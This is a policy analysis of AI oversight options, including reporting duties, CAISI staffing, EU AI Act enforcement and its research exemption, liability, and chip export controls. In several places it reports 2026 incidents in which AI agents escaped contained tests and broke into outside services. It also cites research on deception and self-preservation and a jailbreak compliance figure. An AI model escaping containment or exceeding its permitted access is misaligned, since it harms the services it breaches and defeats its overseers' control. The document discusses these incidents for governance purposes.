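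Faster research would also make current reporting schedules less useful. State laws normally require a summary of internal risks every three months. If AI progress sped up fourfold, three months would bring as much progress as a year does now, and a dangerous model could be built, used and replaced between two summaries.

Toner and colleagues suggest indicators that would help outsiders follow the process. They include:

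- how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones
- how large and complex the tasks are that researchers hand to AI, and how often a person checks the work
- how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI instead of people
- how quickly the company is reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance
- what the company's researchers think is happening

Workshop participants rated researchers' impressions and measurements of research progress as both feasible to collect and especially valuable. Changes in hiring may come too late to be a good warning, because a company could keep employing people after AI had taken over most of their work.

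The state laws require companies to assess risks from internal use, but not to report these indicators. The AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer by requiring a report when an internal model shows, without being prompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Companies would have to report a dangerous capability even if it had not yet hurt anyone, which avoids a major weakness of SB 53's definition. But "materially" is open to dispute. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied greatly with the method, and a company would be tempted to choose a method that kept its estimate below the threshold.

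Better data may not settle the larger dispute about where automation is heading. The workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau had different assumptions about how AI research works, so both could often explain the same evidence. As of August 2026, for example, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while the research group Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. A government with more information would still have to make decisions under uncertainty, but it would be less likely to learn about a major acceleration only when a finished product appeared.

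IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose their risk management practices, incidents, and the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. It would rely on voluntary publication for general information about AI science and the progress of automation. Companies have volunteered such information before. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture and training in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute and data, in 2022. But competition is much fiercer now, and the companies with the most alarming figures may be the least willing to publish them.

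### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

IFP wants CAISI to have 184 employees, about six times as many as its predecessor had in January 2025, and a budget of at least $84 million a year. That budget, about $457,000 per employee, would presumably also cover computing and outside contracts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million. Agreement between these two groups suggests that a larger CAISI could attract support from people who disagree about AI regulation.

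The UK AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, CAISI, according to Bullock. He sees its early successes as evidence that governments should invest in technical talent. The institute has also reported a cybersecurity incident similar to OpenAI's, though less complex. A government with its own testers doesn't have to rely entirely on companies to notice such problems.

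Voluntary federal testing and unstable leadership may constrain CAISI more than money does. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. Under IFP's proposal, CAISI would also sign contracts with frontier companies for safety and security work, and place staff inside the companies to learn about major research projects and internal models.

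CAISI staff placed inside a company could learn far more than they would from a quarterly summary. For example, they might have heard about the Artifactory outage from the engineers who fixed it. But they might come to share the company's outlook, especially if they hope to work there later. CAISI could reduce this risk by moving staff between companies and having someone else review their conclusions.

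IFP also wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance that set out its proposed risk thresholds and the level of human oversight that automated research needs. Such guidelines would make incident reports more useful. An official who learns that AI now designs half of a company's experiments can do little with that number unless someone has already worked out what level should cause concern.

Hiring good people is difficult even with a larger budget. Marsh points out that government salaries are lower than those at AI companies, and that experts who are used to working independently may avoid jobs under managers who don't understand AI. He suggests borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, which could keep paying most of their salaries. A reserve corps under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, could supply more people in an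 emergency. Borrowed staff are quicker to bring in than permanent staff, but they take much of their experience with them when they leave.

States could also share their limited expertise. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Three small state offices might then notice that companies in different states had reported the same kind of failure.

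### A joint committee in Congress

Marsh's proposed joint committee would help Congress get information that companies don't have to report. Its members could subpoena executives and documents, including confidential records, so they could have investigated the July break-in whether or not it met a legal definition of an incident. They could also ask what OpenAI did with the model afterward.

Marsh thinks the current congressional committees are poorly suited to this. The relevant ones are large and overburdened, they have no subcommittees devoted to AI, and few of their members have the necessary background. A small committee could bring together the best-informed members of both chambers and let them discuss classified information in private. Congress also changes more gradually than the executive branch, where a new president can replace the leadership and priorities all at once.

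A committee would be cheaper than a new agency and easier to close if it achieved little. But it couldn't order a company to stop using a model, and any new law it recommended would still have to get through Congress. Its leverage depends on whether lack of understanding is holding Congress back. Dozens of AI bills are already waiting for floor votes, so a better-informed committee might make little difference unless party leaders agreed to schedule those votes. It would be more valuable in an emergency, when leaders were willing to act and needed advice from colleagues they trusted.

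A two-year limit fits the aim of preparing quickly, but much of the benefit would be lost if danger came in the third year. Congress could move the staff and records to a permanent committee when the joint committee closed.

### Secrets and races

Companies worry that disclosure will help competitors and foreign governments. The state laws let them remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from published documents. New York and California also tell officials to limit who can see reports on internal models. These protections make sense, since hackers would value a collection of reports about weaknesses in the leading AI systems. But the protections also make it harder for researchers and journalists to check companies' claims.

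IFP thinks the risk is manageable because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts it wants published, so publication would barely change their relative positions. IFP would limit disclosure of some recent breakthroughs to the government. Its argument seems reasonable for broad measures such as how often people review AI's work, but nobody outside the companies can easily tell which technical details rivals already know.

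Mandatory reporting could also reduce what companies say informally. Some workshop participants with government experience told CSET that frontier companies had been willing to share information with agencies. Once the law specifies what they must disclose, their lawyers may want to approve everything else. A rigid list of required disclosures can also become outdated as AI research changes. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest that governments also use informal requests, invited testimony and partnerships. But informal sharing works best with cooperative companies, and a legal duty matters most for the others.

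Disclosure could make companies race, because a company that learns its rival has automated much of its research may rush to do the same. State reports add little to this risk because they are confidential, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures on automation. The indicators that IFP wants companies to publish could add more.

Clark summarizes *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia about two companies whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. Each would like both to stop, but doesn't know whether the other can be trusted. In the model, as each company learns more about its rival, cooperation can get harder before it gets easier.

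Imagine that two companies are supposed to stop now, but one considers continuing until it can confirm that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes two years, continuing until then is dangerous because a disaster could happen in the meantime. If better disclosure cuts this to three months, waiting for confirmation becomes much safer and more tempting, but if both companies wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, though, cheating brings so little advantage that an agreement to stop can enforce itself.

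In the model, partial transparency is dangerous when trust is moderate. With very little trust, the companies always race until disaster, and with a great deal of trust, they are very likely to stop. Real AI races involve more than two companies, and those companies disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Still, the model is a reason for governments to be careful about relying on slow or incomplete public disclosures to support a slowdown. Quick and reliable checks would be better, and until those exist, confidential reports to a trusted government might avoid some of the problem.

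### Political misuse

Officials could also use this information and expertise against companies they dislike. Bullock acknowledges that a libertarian might expect a government with this capacity to invent reasons to use it, despite promises not to. A reader who commented on his essay raised a related concern, noting that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which had long handled many technology issues, at will. An agency's expertise is less reassuring if the president can easily replace its leaders.

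IFP's proposal to give CAISI a direct line to the White House would help CAISI get a quick response to an urgent warning, but it would also make it easier for the White House to pressure CAISI. Marsh isn't very worried about federal expertise, partly because much of the risk of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. Disclosure reduces that risk by making it harder for a company to build a powerful system without anyone in government knowing.

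Governments can guard against both ignored and invented warnings by having information sent to more than one body. Illinois requires companies to report incidents to its emergency agency and its attorney general, so neither can easily bury a report alone. A bipartisan joint committee could do something similar for the federal government by checking whether CAISI had ignored a warning or was under pressure to invent one. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the most sensitive technical details should go to fewer people than the basic fact that an incident has occurred.

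## Binding safety rules and liability

Officials may learn from a company's report that it is taking a serious risk and still have no power to stop it. Binding rules would let them demand precautions, refuse approval, or make the company pay for harm. The EU's AI Act is the largest test of this approach so far. Its duties for developers of the most capable models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

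### Required precautions

The strictest of these duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (broadly capable models whose failure or misuse could do serious damage across the EU). *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires developers to assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. They must also test the model, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. Competing companies have reason to skip a test that might delay a release. If all of them must run it, a careful company falls less far behind by doing so.

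A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but it is a simple way for companies to show that they comply. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organization Apollo Research, quotes one of the code's main commitments, which is that signatories "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories also have to outline how they plan to develop a model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office may therefore receive information about automated research that US state laws don't require companies to disclose.

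The company makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, so this works only if outsiders can measure danger well enough to challenge a bad decision, and at present they often can't. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting how a model would behave in real use. The researchers rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely. The review covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more dangerous. They also think responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically enough. An honest company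 could therefore meet all the Act's requirements and still miss the danger, and a careless one could choose tests that its model was likely to pass.

### Approval before training or release

Under a licensing system, a company can't proceed with a model until an official approves it, so a slow or understaffed regulator causes delays. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission about their most advanced models but not to get its permission to release them, so they can go ahead even if the regulator is slow. California, New York and Illinois don't require a license either.

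Licensing depends even more heavily on good tests. In a hypothetical example, companies submit 200 models for approval, of which 10 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so officials refuse 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. About 70% of the refusals are mistakes, which would give companies good grounds to demand a looser test, even though the government has already approved 2 dangerous models under the existing one.

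It is also hard to choose when to require the license. Officials who decide before training can check a company's security and plans, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. If they wait until release, the company may already have used the model for months to develop its successor. A license with several checkpoints, including one before internal use, would cover more of the danger but require many more expert staff.

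### Thresholds that trigger duties

Most rules for frontier developers cover models based on their training compute. Companies can estimate compute before training begins, and it is much easier to measure than danger. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. According to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model qualifies, but may argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size.

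Compute thresholds can miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for training its V3 model, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, which is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If each chip averaged 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its top speed, training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. One of the strongest models of its time would then have used about a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. Thresholds can also become too broad, because cheaper chips eventually let many companies train models that exceed them but are no longer close to the frontier.

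The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can designate a model based on other evidence, such as its test results or its reach in the EU market. This only partly solves the problem with S.B. 1047's fixed figure, because someone at the AI Office still has to notice that a small model is dangerous. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) also argues that the EU AI Act's openness to experiment and revision gives companies a less stable set of rules to plan around.

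### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for the harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Legislators therefore don't have to decide which precautions are best. This only works if a court can establish who caused the harm and how much it cost, and if the developer can afford to pay.

The July break-in at Hugging Face roughly fits these conditions, since it had a known victim and a known source, but the parties could still dispute fault. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an AI system broke out of a test, courts would have to decide whether that argument is enough or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent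 the escape.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 0.1% risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $500 million on removing the risk, which is 5% of what removing it would be worth to everyone. If the disaster is loss of control over AI, there may also be no working court to sue in.

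Courts could partly correct this by charging extra for minor accidents that might have been catastrophes. If one type of failure caused 100 minor accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, an extra $100 billion per accident would in theory make developers bear the disaster's full expected cost. But a judge would have to estimate that ratio for a disaster that has never happened, and few companies could pay even one such penalty.

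Compulsory insurance could also help, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to inspect a company's safeguards and charge careless developers more. Car insurers can base prices on millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have no record of catastrophes to use. One flaw in a popular model could also bring claims from thousands of customers at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Its Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, which leaves the government to decide how to cover the rest. A cap on AI liability would keep insurance affordable but remove most of the incentive to prevent the worst cases.

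### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's powers go well beyond those of any US state. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and request access to its source code. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards or make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

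The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, thousands of times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But a company will also consider how likely a fine is. If a developer with €20 billion in revenue expects a 20% chance of a fine at half the maximum, its expected loss is €60 million (0.2 × €300 million), about one day's sales. Losing access to the EU market would probably be a stronger deterrent.

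So far the AI Office has preferred persuasion. The European Commission calls private "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues fail. It may have little alternative, because the unit that oversees the most capable models is small. Christoph cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues would see the staff shortage as a bigger threat to the Act than any flaw in its wording.

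Legislators have already delayed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens EU digital rules, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would have begun six days later. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule, so the delay had little direct effect on the rules most relevant to long-run risk, though it shows that legislators can postpone binding dates in EU law.

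The summer's incidents gave the Commission its first major case. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

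### The research exemption

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened, because it exempts some research and testing. Several parts of the text bear on this question:

| Part of the Act | What it provides | Bearing on the break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research | Could exempt an internal research model |
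| Article 2(8) | Exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, but not real-world testing | Could exempt the tests the agents escaped from |
| Article 55 | Requires developers to address systemic risks from development, as well as from sale and use | Suggests that duties begin before release |
| Recital 97, an explanatory passage | Says when a model used only inside a company counts as being on the market | Could bring an internal model under the Act |

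The break-in at Hugging Face makes the exemption especially important. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. If the Act doesn't cover such models, it misses the systems that companies use to automate their research.

Interpretations differ on whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, by the law firm Weil, advises that the Act generally doesn't apply to purely internal use unless the model is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training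 run until its retirement. Gori replies that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

Pistillo thinks the AI Act's exemption for scientific research is narrow, and compares it with the EU's law on chemicals. That law gives special treatment to scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and has separate rules for research aimed at developing products. By analogy, a small laboratory experiment would be exempt from the AI Act, but using AI on a large scale to build the next commercial model would not. It would also be hard to call a test controlled if the model escaped onto the internet.

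Pistillo also points out that, under the opposite reading, the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt its most capable ones. That seems unlikely to be what legislators wanted, but courts have to interpret the Act's wording. The exception for real-world testing may not settle the matter either, since OpenAI planned a contained test and its agents reached the real world by escaping.

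The Commission has already acted on its broad reading of the Act. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. That reading would make the EU's reporting duty broader than California's, which probably doesn't cover the July break-in. But OpenAI apparently didn't comply, and the public learned of this only later.

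Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if the company only uses it internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut a model down and is now using a different one. Pandit suggests spelling out the safeguards that regulators could require, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem. For internal models, that would be more useful than a recall.

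### The case for acting early

The best evidence for early rules is how quickly the European Commission could respond to the 2026 incidents. Because EU legislators had passed the AI Act in 2024, officials could demand answers within months, while the US Congress was still discussing drafts. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years could reasonably prefer a flawed law already in force to a better one that arrives too late.

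The Act also applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company therefore can't avoid the rules by moving abroad. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a safeguard they add for European customers may also protect people elsewhere.

There is less evidence that the law has changed how companies behave. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* observes that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos matches measures in the code of practice, such as staged access and vetted users. But Anthropic had its own security reasons and might have done the same without the code. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for automated AI research, which is also on the code's list of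 risks, but the companies may have influenced the code as much as it influenced them. The Commission says its dialogues are meant to improve how companies assess risks, but has given no examples. As in California, the law may mainly stop careful companies from dropping their promises.

### How early rules could backfire

Early rules may have the wrong design. European legislators wrote the AI Act as a product-safety law, which is better suited to a model that harms customers than to one that escapes before it is sold. Amending the Act would take time, and legislators who reopen it might weaken other parts.

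A law can also make officials too confident. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, although lawyers doubted that its powers covered the recent incidents. The Act hasn't ended the debate, though, as the Commission's president planned to bring the companies together to discuss pacing.

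Companies could avoid the rules by withholding products from Europe. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Doing so would free a developer from the Act's duties, but its model could still cause a disaster that reached Europe. The EU is a large market, so leading companies have good reason to stay, but they would have less reason if most of their advantage came from models they never sell.

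Another worry is that regulation will entrench the largest companies. If compliance costs €20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with €20 billion in sales and 20% for one with €100 million. A high compute threshold spares most small companies, but a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier would still have to pay. Large companies may also influence the regulator until it serves their interests, which is called regulatory capture. The AI Office developed the code partly with the companies it oversees, deals with them in private, and can draw on very few independent experts. But Meta has refused to sign the code, and two of the most prominent signatories now face possible investigations, both of which would be unusual if the companies had captured the regulator.

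Enforcement could also punish the more open companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their break-ins, and a rival that noticed a similar incident might now keep quiet. Refusing to provide information or access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the main rules, so a company can't count on a smaller fine if it ignores the Commission's questions. But officials can ask only about incidents they have reason to suspect. The Commission could encourage disclosure by reducing fines for companies that report incidents promptly.

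### Whether the EU's rules are spreading

Many European policymakers hope that other countries will copy the Act, as some did with the EU's privacy law. This kind of influence is often called the Brussels effect. The blog post on the Act as a testbed notes that laws in South Korea and Vietnam, and proposals in Canada and Brazil, also treat AI as a product and regulate its safety. This is weak evidence of copying, because product-safety law is much older than the Act.

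Other major countries have taken different approaches. Prabhakar and colleagues find that Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Singapore mostly uses nonbinding guidance, Britain relies on its existing regulators, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law. The EU's delays also make it harder to present the Act as a settled model.

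The first investigations could influence other regulators more than the text of the EU's law. Christoph expects those regulators to watch whether enforcement produces useful safety information or only paperwork. If the AI Office finds a serious weakness in how a company contains its models, officials elsewhere could ask the same company about it without adopting the law. They will have less reason to follow the EU's example if the case turns into years of litigation over the research exemption.

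Countries that copy the Act as written would also copy its uncertainty about unreleased models. They could avoid this by stating that a developer's duties begin when a large training run starts, as the Commission says they already do in Europe.

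## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

The EU's AI Act covers a Chinese developer only if it offers its models in Europe, and no American agency can order a Chinese developer to test a model or delay a release. But the United States can limit these companies' access to hardware, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the earlier worked comparison, the hypothetical chip control became harmful if it was too likely to push a rival into building its own chip industry. The real controls are now four years old, so there is some evidence on whether they are pushing China to do this, but much less on whether a longer American lead improves safety.

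### Why governments control chips

Advanced chips are hard to do without, since a large training run takes tens of thousands of them, and they are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits onto silicon. A government can therefore restrict supply by regulating a handful of companies. IFP argues that policy can durably shape access to compute in a way it can't for algorithms and data.

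Controls on equipment limit how many good chips China can make, and controls on finished chips limit how many it can buy. With less compute, a Chinese developer trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* stresses that restricting chips is only a means to the real goal of limiting advanced AI.

To reduce long-run risk, developers would also have to use their lead to make systems safer. American developers who were a year ahead could in principle spend some months making a dangerous system safe and still stay in front, but a two-week lead wouldn't give them enough time.

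### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first controls on October 7, 2022, and updated them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

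In December 2025 President Trump said his administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number that go to customers in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could still send 500,000 to China. An H200 calculates about as fast as Nvidia's older H100, so those 500,000 chips would have six times the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centers.

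Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a license to supply these chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but the company could still rent computing time from someone else's data center in Malaysia or Thailand. The November licensing rule restricts such rentals when a data center provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

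Morrison Foerster put the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in the export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked data centers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

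In August, IFP listed four gaps in the chip controls and one in the equipment controls. The new rule narrows some of them, and bills in Congress would address others.

| Gap | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Licensed sales, such as the H200 | Allowed under the January conditions; the AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on the most advanced chips into law |
| Smuggling | Five more countries now need licenses; the Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips |
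| Foreign factories making chips for Chinese front companies | The November rule gives factories fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls |
| Renting chips abroad | License needed above the limit; existing services have until February 17, 2027 to get one |
| Lithography machines | Chinese firms can still buy some immersion machines, an older but important type; the MATCH Act would require controls on them across China |

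American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also covers the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 to close the rental loophole. The November rule does much of what the bill would do without waiting for the Senate, but a later administration could drop it as easily as this one dropped the Diffusion Rule. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau will have to enforce it.

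### How large the gap is

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of the Horinger site for Epoch AI. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling equipment on each roof, and estimated how much heat it could remove. From this they calculated that the computers inside could draw roughly 286 megawatts across four buildings. They then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use, to estimate which chips were in the three buildings already running.

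The estimate was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if that site's estimate is correct. One site can't represent a whole country, but Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese data centers likely to match or slightly exceed its capacity.

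China is shorter of good chips than of data centers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States, though published estimates of the Chinese figure differ fifteenfold. The gap in chip production is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 6 million. Huawei's newest chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because US controls keep SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, from getting the best lithography machines, and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready by then.

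Chinese developers make up some of the difference with foreign chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and network power, that would be around a million H100s.

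Renting adds about another million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the rented total could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's newest chip is half as fast as an H100. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips were that fast, they would equal about 750,000 H100s. These figures come from different methods and may overlap. If they are even roughly right, smuggling and renting now matter more to Chinese developers than a year of Huawei's production, and stopping them would widen the gap sooner than new limits on equipment would.

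Enforcement has been a weak point. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the November rule as a possible response to the Commerce Department's critics. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips.

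Most estimates put total American compute at six to ten times China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of a combined total and China 12%. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang from November 2026, puts the ratio at about seven, and IFP puts it at about ten. IFP also estimates that the American advantage in *producing* AI compute is 50 to 100 times. Licensed sales, smuggling, renting and foreign factories erase most of that advantage.

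### Why Chinese models are still close

The gap between American and Chinese models is small. IFP estimates the American lead at about eight months, and Wang estimates it at six to nine. Two of the strongest Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

Foreign chips are part of the explanation. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips through a cloud service in Thailand. Another part is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP cites an industry estimate that countering it would add about seven months to the American lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese companies have also worked hard on efficiency because they had less compute. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments,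 which use compute.

Without the controls, there might be no gap at all, so an eight-month gap doesn't show that they have failed. But the controls can't be credited with all eight months, since American companies also have more money and attract many of the world's best researchers. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the compute advantage from ten times to well over a hundred, but that this would add only several months to the lead, which suggests diminishing returns.

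### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In a close race, it says, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they were ahead. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends.

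Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company could match a Chinese rival's pace with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. The American company has about 3.5 times as much compute, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, which the US could suddenly lose if China stole a model's weights.

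Both arguments show that American developers could slow down, but it is less clear that they would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other at least as closely as with anyone in China, so even with an eight-month national lead, none of them could slow down alone for eight months without risking falling behind the others. They would have to slow down together, either because the government required it or because they agreed to. A company with more chips can also use all of them to go faster.

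The thinking behind the controls could make this worse. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to the belief that whoever builds AGI first will use it to gain a strategic advantage. Officials who believe that have a strong reason to use any lead to reach AGI first. An essay in Lawfare rejects this approach altogether. It disputes the claims that denying technology to China keeps the United States ahead and that Americans shouldn't regulate AI at home because China won't.

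### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei. Marsh worries that this makes chip controls less effective over time, because China ends up with a supply that the US can't cut off. Marsh thinks equipment controls are somewhat better, since they make it harder for Huawei to supply those companies. But they also give China a reason to develop its own chipmaking machines, which could outweigh the delay to Huawei in the long run.

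Anthropic answers that the Chinese government was spending enormous sums on chips years before the controls, and that China still lags far behind. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. These points are fair about subsidies but weaker about demand for Chinese chips, because Huawei would probably sell fewer chips, and learn less from its customers, if they could buy Nvidia's instead.

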